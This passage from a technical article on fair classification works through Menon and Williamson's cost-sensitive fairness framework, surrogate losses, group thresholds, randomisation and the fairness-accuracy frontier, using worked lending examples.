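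The method depends on accurate probability estimates. The first applicant in the pair had a score of −0.01, so estimating the chance of repayment at 57% instead of 55% would have reversed the decision. Elkan's warning about naive Bayesian models applies more strongly here because the method uses two sets of probabilities, and errors in either can change the decision.

Hardt and colleagues bound the expected loss that estimation errors can add when an attribute-aware rule must satisfy equality of opportunity exactly. The bound depends on d, the largest difference between the share of people whose estimated probability is above a threshold and the share whose true probability is, over all thresholds and for either group and either outcome. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best fair rule based on the estimates has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above that of the best fair rule based on the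 true probabilities. With d = 0.02 the bound is 0.057, more than half the savings rule's entire risk of 0.105, so it is reassuring only if the estimates are very good. The bound also assumes that the bank knows the exact joint distribution of the estimates, groups and outcomes, so it ignores sampling error.

In the preprint, Menon and Williamson left for future work the questions of whether the plug-in rule approaches the optimal one as the amount of data grows and how much a finite sample hurts its performance. Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues later proved this kind of convergence for a related plug-in method for equality of opportunity, which uses unlabelled data to set the group thresholds.

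### Training on surrogate losses instead

The more usual way to train a classifier is to minimise its errors directly. A yes-or-no error is hard to minimise because it jumps between 0 and 1, so researchers replace it with a smooth surrogate loss. The logistic loss, for instance, grows steadily as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. It is also convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, so a training algorithm that moves downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall.

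The combined risk causes trouble here because it subtracts the second risk. The sum of two convex functions is convex, but the difference need not be. Menon and Williamson write that the surrogate objective will be non-convex whenever the sensitive loss is nonlinear. That is too strong. If both losses are logistic, the curvature of each applicant's term is a positive number times

(1 − c)η + c(1 − η) − λ[(1 − c̄)η̄ + c̄(1 − η̄)]

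With c = 0.5 and c̄ = 0.6, the part before λ is always 0.5 and the square bracket lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The objective is therefore convex for any λ up to 0.83, including the 0.2 used for the pair. If λ is above 0.83, the objective may curve downwards for some applicants. Above 1.25, it curves downwards for all of them, and the algorithm can lower the objective without limit by making the model's scores more and more extreme.

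Their other complaint holds for small weights too. A suitably scaled convex surrogate is an upper bound on the true error. Lowering that bound is useful for the target risk, because the risk can't exceed it. But the bank wants the sensitive risk to be high, and a high upper bound doesn't guarantee that. A few people whose group the model guesses wrongly with great confidence can raise the average surrogate loss a lot while hardly changing the acceptance rates.

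Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, whom Menon and Williamson cite as an example of the surrogate approach, had a way round the convexity problem. They train an ordinary linear model but limit the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary:

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) θ·xᵢ

Here zᵢ is applicant i's group, z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, and θ contains the model's parameters. This expression is linear in θ, so bounding it above and below leaves the training problem convex. The trained model doesn't need the applicant's group.

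The covariance can misjudge fairness because it measures distances rather than decisions. Suppose four people in group 1 have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group 0 have 1, 1, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model accepts three people from group 1 and two from group 0. Zhang and colleagues give a dataset with the same mismatch, where the linear surrogate is 0 but the true difference in acceptance rates is 0.25. In another of their examples, the true difference is 0 but the surrogate is 0.5, so a limit on the surrogate would rule out a fair classifier. To fix this, they use a convex surrogate for one side of the fairness limit and a concave one for the other. This keeps the problem convex, and they derive bounds on the true difference from the surrogate values.

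Zafar and colleagues' own optimisation problem is no longer convex for fairness measures based on error rates, such as equality of opportunity. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), they constrain a covariance that counts only misclassified people. The constraints are differences of convex functions, and they solve the problem with a heuristic.

Later research has continued to address the mismatch between surrogate and true fairness. According to *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), the gap tends to be larger for surrogates with no upper bound, such as Zafar and colleagues' covariance. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) gives up convexity and enforces hard constraints to bound the actual violation of demographic parity in the training data.

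The plug-in method avoids these problems because it never trains on the difference of the two risks. It fits each logistic regression as a separate convex problem and does the subtraction afterwards. Its decision boundary is generally curved, though, even when both regressions use linear scores, so a lender that needs a simple linear scorecard might prefer Zafar and colleagues' method, regardless of which is more accurate on data.

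### Earlier rules for exact fairness

Group-specific thresholds predate 2017. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied judges who must detain or release defendants before trial. The paper's objective is to maximise the average of (η(x) − c)f(x), where f(x) = 1 means detention, η is the probability of a violent crime if the defendant is released, and c is the cost of detaining someone in units of crime prevented. Apart from a constant and a change of sign, this is the target risk. The paper proves that the best rule with equal detention rates has one threshold per group, as does the best rule with equal false-positive rates.

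When detention rates must be equal, the best rule applies a threshold to each group, because whatever share of a group the judge detains, it is best to detain the riskiest people in it. Menon and Williamson's formula also shows that the two thresholds are λ apart, which this argument doesn't establish.

Menon and Williamson said they knew of no earlier work on optimal classifiers for approximate fairness. However, Corbett-Davies and colleagues remark, in the version of their paper published in August 2017, that threshold rules remain optimal when false-positive rates may differ by a fixed amount, though they give no formula for that case.

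They also assume that risk scores are spread continuously, so that no group of people shares exactly the same score. Hardt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they show that two fixed thresholds are enough for equality of opportunity. The bank's population does not meet this assumption, so with fixed thresholds the acceptance rate among repayers can only be 0%, 57%, 91% or 100% in group 1 and 0%, 36%, 68% or 100% in group 0. The rates are equal only if the bank refuses everyone or accepts everyone.

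With randomisation the bank can do much better. It lends to everyone with savings in group 0, to everyone with a long record in group 1, and to a random 31% of people with short records in group 1. Both rates are then 68%, and the risk rises only from 0.105 to 0.112. With c̄ = 0.653, this policy minimises the combined risk at λ = 0.13, where people with short records in group 1 have a score of exactly zero. Any treatment of these people would minimise the combined risk, so the 31% has to come from the fairness requirement itself. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proves more generally that the optimal fair rule is a threshold for each group, possibly with randomisation at the threshold.

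Hardt and colleagues also consider equalised odds, a stricter standard that requires equal acceptance rates across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. Meeting this standard may require choosing randomly between two thresholds within a group, even when scores are continuous. Menon and Williamson's combined risk has only one sensitive risk and one weight, so it cannot impose both conditions at once.

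Both of these earlier papers let the decision-maker use the group. Hardt and colleagues prove that an optimal fair rule then needs only two facts about a person, the group and η(x, ȳ), because the rest of the file adds no information about repayment once these are known. A lender that may not use the group cannot apply this rule. Under demographic parity, Menon and Williamson's formula replaces the group with the estimate η̄(x), so two numbers per applicant are still enough.

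## What the weight and the two costs do: a worked population

A bank that is allowed to use group membership compares each applicant's chance of repayment with a threshold of c + λ(1 − c̄) in group 1 and c − λc̄ in group 0. Both thresholds equal the target cost c when the weight λ is zero, and they move apart by λ as it increases. The sensitive cost c̄ determines how much of that gap comes from each group. At c̄ = 0.6, group 0's threshold falls by 60% of λ and group 1's rises by 40% of λ.

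The weight and the two costs do not set a level of fairness by themselves, because the number of people who gain or lose a loan when a threshold moves depends on how many have a repayment chance close to it. The population below is invented to illustrate this. It again has 600 applicants in group 1 and 400 in group 0, but the bank now knows everyone's group and sorts people by their chance of repaying instead of their savings.

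| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.45 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 40 |

In total 524 people would repay: 57% of group 1 and 45.5% of group 0. With c = 0.5 and λ = 0, the bank lends to everyone at 0.6 or 0.8, which is 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. It lends to 148 people who default and refuses 192 who would have repaid, so it is wrong about 340 of the 1,000, an error of 34.0%. (At c = 0.5 the target risk is half the error, here 0.17.)

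| c | c̄ | λ | Accepted, group 1 | Accepted, group 0 | Disparate-impact factor | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 to 1/12 | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 34.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/12, lending to 60% of tied applicants | 60% | 48% | 0.8 | 34.72% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/12 to 1/4 | 60% | 60% | 1 | 35.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/4 to 1/3 | 30% | 60% | 2 | 38.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/3 to 3/4 | 30% | 100% | 3.3 | 45.2% |
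| 0.5 | 0.6 | above 3/4 | 0% | 100% | undefined | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 37.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 39.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 37.6% |

### Raising the weight

In this example, c stays at 0.5 and c̄ is set to 0.6, the share of applicants in group 1, so that the sensitive risk follows the mean difference. As λ rises from zero, the thresholds move apart, but at first no decision changes because nobody's chance of repaying lies between 0.45 and 0.6. Group 0's threshold reaches 0.45 at λ = 1/12. Just above that weight, the bank lends to all 120 people in group 0 whose chance of repaying is 0.45, which raises the group's acceptance rate from 30% to 60% and brings the two groups to parity. Of these 120 new borrowers, 54 repay and 66 default, so the bank makes 12 more mistakes than it did by refusing them all.

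Near the jump, a tiny change in λ can reverse every decision. A bank that rounds 1/12 to 0.083 lends to none of the 120 people, but at 0.084 it lends to all of them. Small changes have little effect at higher values of λ. At 0.15, the thresholds are 0.56 and 0.41, and no applicant in either group is within 0.03 of their threshold, so errors of 0.03 in the estimates would not change any decision.

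Above λ = 1/4, group 1's threshold rises above 0.6 and 180 people in group 1 no longer get loans. Group 1's lending rate falls to 30% while group 0's stays at 60%, which is the original disparity with the groups swapped. The bank now refuses people in group 1 who have a 60% chance of repaying and lends to people in group 0 who have a 45% chance.

A bank that minimizes the combined risk doesn't stop at parity, because the sensitive risk keeps growing as group 0's lending rate rises above group 1's. At λ = 0.3, the parity policy has a combined risk of 0.176 − 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.104. The reversed policy has a higher target risk, but its combined risk is 0.194 − 0.3 × 0.312 = 0.100, so the bank prefers it. Beyond λ = 3/4, the bank lends to everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, and is wrong about more than half of its applicants.

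The same pattern holds much more widely. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that as the weight rises, group 1's lead in acceptance rates never grows and, for positive weights, the error never falls. Their result allows the lead to become negative. They avoid this reversal by asking the user for a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap in either direction, and then using the weight closest to zero that meets it. With a tolerance of zero, this bank's weight would be just above 1/12.

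That weight depends on the whole population, so finding it takes some searching. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) give an upper limit for the search in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. Converted to the scale used here, their limit for demographic parity is λ = 1.25, where group 1's threshold reaches 1. They then use bisection, which tries the middle of the range and keeps the half that must contain the answer. For this bank, λ = 0.625 and λ = 0.3125 both reverse the disparity, but the third try, λ = 0.156, gives parity.

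### Why no weight gives a factor of 0.8

Suppose the bank would accept a disparate-impact factor of 0.8, the four-fifths threshold in the federal hiring guidelines, which the Justice Department has called unconstitutional. With group 1's rate at 60%, group 0 would need a rate of 48%, but raising λ moves group 0's rate from 30% to 60% with no value in between.

Other costs would not help. If the bank treats everyone at the same level of the same group alike, group 1's rate can only be 0%, 30%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and group 0's can only be 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100%. The nearest ratios these rates can produce on either side of 0.8 are 0.75 and 1. Setting the sensitive cost to 0.652, the value that suits a factor of 0.8 in this population, only moves the jump from λ = 0.083 to λ = 0.077.

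A deterministic rule can reach a ratio of exactly 0.8 if it doesn't use thresholds, but no bank would want it. The most accurate such rule lends to people with a 45% or 80% chance of repaying and refuses those with a 60% chance. It accepts 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, with an error of 41.6%.

Randomising among tied applicants works far better. At λ = 1/12, the 120 people in group 0 with a 45% chance have a score of zero, so the bank can lend to any number of them without changing the combined risk. If it lends to a random 60% of them, or 72 people, group 0's rate is (120 + 72)/400 = 48% and the factor is 0.8. The error rises to 34.72%, and the increase is 60% of what it would be if the bank lent to all 120.

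Menon and Williamson suggest settling ties in favour of the original problem. Here the tied applicants are more likely to default than to repay, so under that rule the bank would refuse all 120 and return to a factor of 0.5.

Randomising lowers this bank's error by about half a percentage point compared with the parity policy. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) shows that it can lower error much more, using an even smaller population. Half of the people belong to an advantaged group and all have a 75% chance of a good outcome. The other half belong to a disadvantaged group, where half have a 50% chance and the rest have none. Without randomness, parity requires accepting everybody or nobody, and the error is 50% either way. Accepting a random half of the advantaged group and everyone in the disadvantaged group who has a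 50% chance also gives parity, with an error of 37.5%.

They prove that the best rule with exact parity never has to randomise at more than one level in each group. That limits the number of applicants whose outcome is random, but someone at that level could still apply twice and get two different answers. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge this drawback.

The jump is this big because 30% of group 0 share a single repayment chance. If those 120 people's chances were instead spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.50, group 0's rate would rise smoothly with λ and the factor would reach 0.8 at λ = 0.1, with no lottery. Sharma and colleagues assume this kind of smoothness. Without it, a bisection search for a gap of 12 percentage points would converge on 1/12 without ever finding one, because the gap is 30 points on one side and zero on the other. Zeng and colleagues treat populations with ties separately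 and show that the optimal rules for them must randomise carefully.

### Changing the sensitive cost

At c̄ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the bank reaches parity by lending to fewer people in group 1, whereas at c̄ = 0.6 it did so by lending to more people in group 0. Group 1's threshold has risen by 0.18 to 0.68, so the bank now rejects the 180 people at 0.6. Group 0's threshold has fallen by only 0.02 to 0.48, so the bank accepts nobody new. Each group has an acceptance rate of 30%, and the error is 37.6%.

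To see why, write the sensitive risk in terms of the acceptance rates r₁ and r₀:

CS(f; D̄, c̄) = π̄(1 − c̄) + c̄(1 − π̄)r₀ − (1 − c̄)π̄r₁

At c̄ = 0.6, the part of the sensitive risk that depends on the bank's decisions is 0.24r₀ − 0.24r₁, so only the difference between the rates matters. A ten-point rise for group 0 adds as much as a ten-point cut for group 1. At c̄ = 0.1, that part becomes 0.04r₀ − 0.54r₁. The cut then adds 0.054 to the sensitive risk and the rise adds 0.004, so the cut counts as 13.5 times as large an improvement in fairness.

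A cost this low, like any c̄ below π̄, also rewards refusals when the bank accepts both groups at the same rate. The sensitive risk rises from 0.24 when the bank accepts 60% of each group to 0.39 when it accepts 30%.

Parity at 30% is levelling down, because group 1 loses 180 loans compared with λ = 0 and group 0 gains none. The bank makes 300 loans, against 600 under parity at 60%. The two policies score the same on demographic parity and nearly the same on equality of opportunity. Among people who would repay, the bank accepts 73.7% of group 1 and 73.6% of group 0 under the 60% policy, and 42.1% and 44.0% under the 30% policy.

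Levelling down is also less accurate. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the most accurate rule with exact parity can be found by checking only the acceptance rates at which either group has no one left to accept at some level.

| Acceptance rate in both groups | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 52.4% |
| 10% | 46.4% |
| 30% | 37.6% |
| 60% | 35.2% |
| 80% | 39.6% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

The 60% policy therefore has the lowest error of any rule with equal acceptance rates, randomised or not. The bank does not choose it at c̄ = 0.1 because the sensitive risk no longer measures the gap between the groups. The bank also stops at parity only by chance, since at the same c̄ a λ between 1/3 and 1/2 makes it reject everyone in group 1 while still accepting 30% of group 0.

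In this population, as λ rises, the bank first raises group 0's acceptance rate from 30% to 60% if c̄ is above 1/3, and first lowers group 1's from 60% to 30% if c̄ is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3, both changes happen at λ = 0.15, so the groups swap acceptance rates without passing through parity. The bank can also overshoot parity in a different way when c̄ is very high. At c̄ = 0.9 and λ = 0.25, it still accepts 60% of group 1 but lends to everyone in group 0, including the 160 people of whom 70% will default.

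### Changing the target cost

The target cost c is the probability of repayment above which the bank lends when fairness has no weight (λ = 0). At c = 0.7, a default costs 7/3 times as much as a lost customer, so the bank lends only to people with an 80% chance of repaying, who make up 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0.

The choice of c changes the fairness measures even when λ is zero. At c = 0.4 the bank lends to 80% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a factor of 0.75. The factor falls to 0.5 at c = 0.5 and 0.33 at c = 0.7, while the mean difference at these three values of c is −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2. The bank could improve its factor just by lowering c, but then c would no longer reflect what its mistakes cost.

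A weight chosen for one target cost may not suit another. At c = 0.7 and c̄ = 0.6, a λ just above 1/12 changes nothing, and group 0's loan rate reaches group 1's only when λ passes 1/6. When λ is above 1/4, group 1 gets no loans, whereas at c = 0.5 the same weight left it with a loan rate of 30%.

When the weight is between 1/6 and 1/4, the bank accepts 30% of each group. This adds 80 borrowers from group 0, of whom 48 repay and 32 default. The error counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it falls from 39.2% to 37.6% because more of these borrowers repay than default. But the bank gives defaults more weight. At c = 0.7, the 32 defaults outweigh the 48 repayments, and the target risk rises from 0.135 to 0.143.

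Each person gets the same decision under this policy as under the one the bank reached with c = 0.5 and c̄ = 0.1. Compared with λ = 0, the bank made 180 fewer loans to group 1 in that case and makes 80 more to group 0 in this one. An outsider who saw only the final decisions could not tell whether the bank had levelled up or down, because that depends on whom it would have accepted at λ = 0.

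## The fairness frontier and the points a weighted objective can miss

A bank that chooses a weight finds out only afterwards how fair its lending is. A regulator would more naturally set a level of fairness first and then ask what it costs. Menon and Williamson call the answer the fairness frontier. For a floor τ on the fairness measure, it is

F(τ) = lowest target risk of any classifier with fairness at least τ − lowest target risk of any classifier

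They use the symmetrised measure, so a bank cannot meet the floor by reversing the disparity. The classifier may be any function of the file, randomised or not. F therefore describes the population and doesn't depend on how the bank trains its models.

F never falls as τ rises, because raising the floor can only rule out classifiers. For example, every classifier that meets a floor of 0.2 also meets a floor of 0.1.

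The frontier is also convex, so each equal increase in the fairness floor raises the lowest achievable target risk by at least as much as the one before. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each applicant, whether to use the best classifier for a floor of 0.1 or the best one for a floor of 0.2. Cost-sensitive risks are averages over applicants, so this mixture's target risk is halfway between those of the two classifiers, and its sensitive risk is at least 0.15. The best classifier for a floor of 0.15 has a target risk no higher than the mixture's, so F(0.15) is at most the average of F(0.1) and F(0.2). The same argument works for any two floors and any coin, including a biased one.

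Menon and Williamson warn that this result does not cover the disparate-impact factor. Suppose a bank accepts 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, and it loses the least accuracy by raising the factor through refusing people in group 1, with each refusal losing the same amount. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 0.75 means cutting group 1's rate by 20 points, to 40%. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 takes only another 10 points. The first half of the improvement loses twice as much accuracy as the second, so the frontier curves in the direction that lets a weighted objective miss points on it.

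### From a fairness floor to a weight

Suppose there are finitely many kinds of applicant, and a share m(x) of all applicants have file x. Leaving out constants, the bank's problem is to choose f(x) for every x so as to

minimise T(f) = Σ m(x)(c − η(x)) f(x)

subject to L ≤ S(f) ≤ U, where S(f) = Σ m(x)(c̄ − η̄(x)) f(x)

and 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 for every x

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve quickly even with many thousands of variables. L and U are the edges of the band that the symmetrised floor creates. For the standard sensitive risk, L = τ − (1 − c̄)π̄ and U = (1 − π̄)c̄ − τ. The preprint has τ and 1 − τ instead because its proof drops the constants. Dropping them mislabels the level of fairness, but the problem is still linear.

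A linear programme has an optimal solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. At any corner of this region, at most one f(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1. The bank therefore needs a lottery for at most one kind of applicant.

The link to the combined risk comes from duality, a way of replacing constraints with charges. Take any two non-negative numbers λ₁ and λ₂. For every classifier inside the band,

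T(f) ≥ T(f) − λ₁(S(f) − L) − λ₂(U − S(f))

because neither bracket is negative. The right-hand side is equal to

T(f) − (λ₁ − λ₂)S(f) + λ₁L − λ₂U

Apart from constants, this is the combined risk with λ = λ₁ − λ₂. For every choice of λ₁ and λ₂, minimising it over all classifiers, ignoring the band, gives the bank a lower bound on the target risk of any classifier inside the band. Strong duality for linear programmes guarantees that the highest of these bounds equals the true minimum, provided some classifier meets the floor. So for every attainable floor there is a λ at which the lowest combined risk gives the exact cost of fairness.

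That λ is also the slope of the frontier, which is the extra target risk per unit of extra sensitive risk. In the population of the previous section, the bank's move to parity at λ = 1/12 adds 0.006 to the target risk and 0.072 to the sensitive risk, a ratio of 1/12.

### Whose decisions change

Proposition 8 of Menon and Williamson's 2018 paper expresses the cost in terms of individual applicants. If the optimal classifier involves no lottery, F(τ) is the average over the population of

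|η(x) − c| if the fairness correction changes the decision about x, and 0 otherwise

Accepting an applicant adds c − η(x) to the target risk, so reversing the best decision about an applicant adds the distance between η(x) and c. With c = 0.5, refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.05, and refusing someone certain to repay adds 0.5.

Menon and Williamson relate the frontier to the "disalignment" of η and η̄, and remark that a fairness constraint has less effect when disalignment is high. The remark fits a result in the preprint about how much fairness the bank gets for free. With no constraint, the bank follows Elkan's rule. The sensitive risk of that rule is the sum of two parts:

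- the lowest sensitive risk that any classifier can have, which is high when the files say little about the group
- the average of |η̄(x) − c̄| over the people for whom η and η̄ lie on opposite sides of their thresholds, counting everyone else as 0

The more people there are on opposite sides, the worse the lending decisions are as a guess at the group, and the higher the floor can go before it costs anything. (The savings rule of the first section has no one on opposite sides at c̄ = 0.6, so its whole sensitive risk of 0.16 comes from the first part.)

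The formula for the cost looks much like the second part, and the preprint describes it as a measure of disalignment too. But a larger value now means a higher cost, which seems to contradict the remark. The contradiction disappears once we work out whose decisions change. The correction changes the decision about x when η − c and the score η − c − λ(η̄ − c̄) have opposite signs, so that their product is negative. Multiplying out gives

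(η − c)² < λ(η − c)(η̄ − c̄)

The left-hand side cannot be negative. If λ is positive, the inequality therefore requires η and η̄ to be on the same side of their thresholds, and λ|η̄ − c̄| to be larger than |η − c|. In this case, the loss in accuracy comes entirely from people whose two probabilities are aligned. The remark about disalignment is right, but calling the formula for this loss a measure of disalignment is misleading. If λ is negative because Elkan's rule favours group 0, the people whose decisions change have η and η̄ on opposite sides of their thresholds, and disalignment increases the loss in accuracy.

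In an example from the preprint, each applicant's file is a single number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Everyone above 0 repays and everyone else defaults. Group 1 consists of the people above t, where t is between 0 and 1, and both costs are 0.5. Elkan's rule lends to everyone above 0. If its decisions are used to guess group membership, they are wrong only for people between 0 and t, who make up t/2 of the population, so the rule's sensitive risk is t/4. That level of fairness requires no loss of accuracy.

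To go further, the bank must lend to people below 0 or refuse people above t. For every 1% of applicants whose decisions it changes, the target risk and the sensitive risk both rise by 0.005. The frontier is therefore a straight line, F(τ) = τ − t/4, from τ = t/4 to τ = 0.25, the highest value the symmetrised risk can take.

| t | Share in group 1 | Free level of fairness | Cost of the highest level, 0.25 | Cost of demographic parity |
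| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.028 |

As t rises, η and η̄ disagree about more people, more fairness is free and the rest costs less, as the remark predicts.

The last two columns differ because a sensitive cost of 0.5 measures parity only when the groups are equally large. At t = 0.5, the bank can reach 0.25, the fairest level under that cost, by refusing everyone in group 1 while still lending to a third of group 0. Parity would require lending to a third of each group.

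The added risk depends on how far η is from c, as well as on alignment. In a variant of the example, the chance of repaying rises gradually with x, as η = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Elkan's rule still lends to everyone above 0, so the free level is the same. But at t = 0.5, reaching 0.25 now adds 0.015 to the risk instead of 0.125. The bank can lend to people between −0.5 and 0, whose chances of repaying are between 38% and 50%, so each of these loans is only slightly worse than a refusal. The frontier is curved because the bank starts with the people closest to the threshold, and each further loan is a little worse than the last.

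### The right weight can return the wrong classifier

Duality guarantees that the lowest combined risk at some λ gives the right cost, but a classifier with that risk may not meet the floor.

The example in which everyone's repayment is certain has t = 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. For any positive λ below 1, the bank follows Elkan's rule, with a sensitive risk of 0.125. For any λ above 1, it completely reverses that rule, lending to everyone up to t and refusing everyone above it, with a sensitive risk of 0.5. Only λ = 1 corresponds to the floor, and at that weight everybody below 0 or above t has a score of exactly zero. Any treatment of these people therefore minimises the combined risk, and most treatments miss the floor.

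The problem is worse at t = 0, where η̄ = η and c̄ = c, so the target risk and the sensitive risk are equal for every classifier. At λ = 1 the combined risk is their difference, which is zero whatever the bank does, so every rule is optimal, including refusing everyone. Menon and Williamson point out this extreme case in an appendix to the preprint.

The remedy is again to randomise, here by mixing the rules on either side of the jump. At t = 0.5, a bank that applies the reversed rule to a random third of applicants and Elkan's rule to the rest has a sensitive risk of 0.125 + (0.5 − 0.125)/3 = 0.25. It meets the floor at the lowest possible cost, 0.125.

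Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that neither group's scores have an atom at any value of η strictly between 0 and 1. An atom is a single value shared by a positive fraction of people, such as a repayment chance of exactly 0.45 for 30% of a group. They state that, under this assumption, every classifier on the frontier minimises the weighted objective for some λ.

Their proof represents each classifier as a point, with error on one axis and disparity on the other. These points fill a convex region. A classifier on the frontier lies on the region's edge, so some straight line passes through it with the whole region on one side. The line's slope gives λ, and no classifier has a lower weighted sum than the frontier classifier. This argument also covers continuous populations, for which Menon and Williamson caution that linear programming duality is subtler.

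The line exists with or without atoms, as long as the bank may randomise. Without atoms, hardly anyone is exactly at a threshold, so the classifier that minimises the objective is essentially unique and a search over λ will find it. The assumption is slightly too weak to guarantee this. It allows the example with t = 0.5, where every η is 0 or 1, but there the bank switches from lending to all of group 1 to lending to none of it as λ rises, and skips the parity policy. Zeng and colleagues assume that η has a probability density, which also rules out atoms at 0 and 1. They prove that the frontier then consists of the rules with weights between zero and the weight that gives exact parity, up to differences that affect neither error nor disparity.

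Real scores often have atoms, which are values that many people share. A decision tree gives everyone in the same leaf the same score, and many lenders round their scores. But small atoms cause only small jumps in acceptance rates. If no score is shared by more than 1% of a group, moving the threshold past one score changes that group's acceptance rate by at most one percentage point.

### When the bank must choose from a limited set of classifiers

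So far the bank could use any function of the file, but in practice it may have to choose from a smaller set, such as linear scorecards or neural networks of a fixed size. Mixing the decisions of two linear scorecards does not generally produce another linear scorecard, so the argument for convexity fails.

Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, object on these grounds to methods that minimise error plus λ times unfairness. They look for Pareto-optimal classifiers, meaning those for which no alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in the other. A weighted sum can find such a classifier only if it lies on the convex hull of the frontier. Suppose a bank has three scorecards:

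| Scorecard | Error | Unfairness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 |

All three are Pareto optimal, and B may be what the bank wants. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if λ is above 0.47, and a lower one than C only if λ is below 0.2, so no weight selects B. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to a weighted-sum method for choosing policies that must be fair in two ways.

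Wei and Niethammer instead use Chebyshev scalarisation. They rescale error and unfairness so that the best value of each is 0, multiply error by 1 − λ and unfairness by λ, and minimise the larger product. If the worst scorecard on each measure has the value 1, then at λ = 0.5 A and C both score 0.5 and B scores 0.35, so the bank picks B. Varying λ can find every Pareto-optimal classifier, whatever the frontier's shape. The method can also return classifiers that are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that another classifier may be better on one measure and equal on the other.

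*A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021) criticises the method for assuming, without justification, that the objectives add up to a constant. The formula doesn't require this. Its weights add up to 1, but the rescaled error and unfairness add up to 1 for A and 1.2 for B.

Wei and Niethammer's experiments are weaker evidence than the theory. On each dataset, they trained 1,500 networks with their method and 1,500 with an adversarial method. Much like the combined risk, the adversarial method minimises the target loss minus a multiple of an adversary's loss in guessing the group. They then discarded every network that another one beat. On income data with sex as the sensitive variable, this left 44 of their networks and 13 adversarial ones. The counts were 33 and 9 with race as the sensitive variable, and 89 and 27 on recidivism data. However, they compared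 the networks using the fairness measure on which they had trained their own, and the two methods had different training schedules, so the gap may have little to do with how each method combines its two objectives. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) more directly compares a weighted sum with a search method that does not assume convexity, on the same income data. The two frontiers looked similar, although the search needed fewer settings to cover much of its frontier.

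Weights are also enough for some restricted sets of models. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) proves that weights trace the whole frontier between two groups' risks if the risks are convex in the model's parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex. Averaging two models' parameters then replaces the coin toss. The risks are convex for many smooth losses, but not for yes-or-no errors.

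If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to choose between A and C, its expected error is 0.15 and its unfairness is 0.15. This beats B, so B is no longer Pareto optimal and the bank loses nothing when a weighted sum misses it. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) proves a corresponding result for accuracy and fairness measures based on information theory, where the best randomised frontier fills in the dents in the deterministic one.

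Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn this idea into a training method. They note that Menon and Williamson studied the best possible classifier given unlimited data, whereas their method works with any family of classifiers and a finite sample. The user sets a tolerance instead of a weight, and the method looks for the probability distribution over classifiers in the family with the lowest training error within that tolerance. Both error and acceptance rates are averages over the distribution, so the problem is linear again, even if the original family is irregular.

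They solve it as a game between two players. One player sets a non-negative multiplier for each fairness constraint, and the other chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of error and the penalties from those multipliers. If that classifier accepts too few people from group 0, the first player raises the multiplier for the constraint it violates, and the second trains a new classifier. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its average play. The final rule picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision, and it needs the applicant's group only if the classifiers use it.

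The second player's task is ordinary training with weighted examples, which a bank could also use for the combined risk. Accepting a past applicant with outcome y and group ȳ adds (c − y) − λ(c̄ − ȳ) to the total. With c = 0.5, c̄ = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, this gives the following weights:

| Past applicant | Label in training | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 0, repaid | Accept | 0.8 |
| Group 0, defaulted | Refuse | 0.2 |
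| Group 1, repaid | Accept | 0.3 |
| Group 1, defaulted | Refuse | 0.7 |

Without the fairness term, every weight would be 0.5. With it, the learner gives more weight to good borrowers in group 0 and to defaulters in group 1. If λ is above 0.83, the total for defaulters in group 0 becomes negative, and their label changes to "accept".

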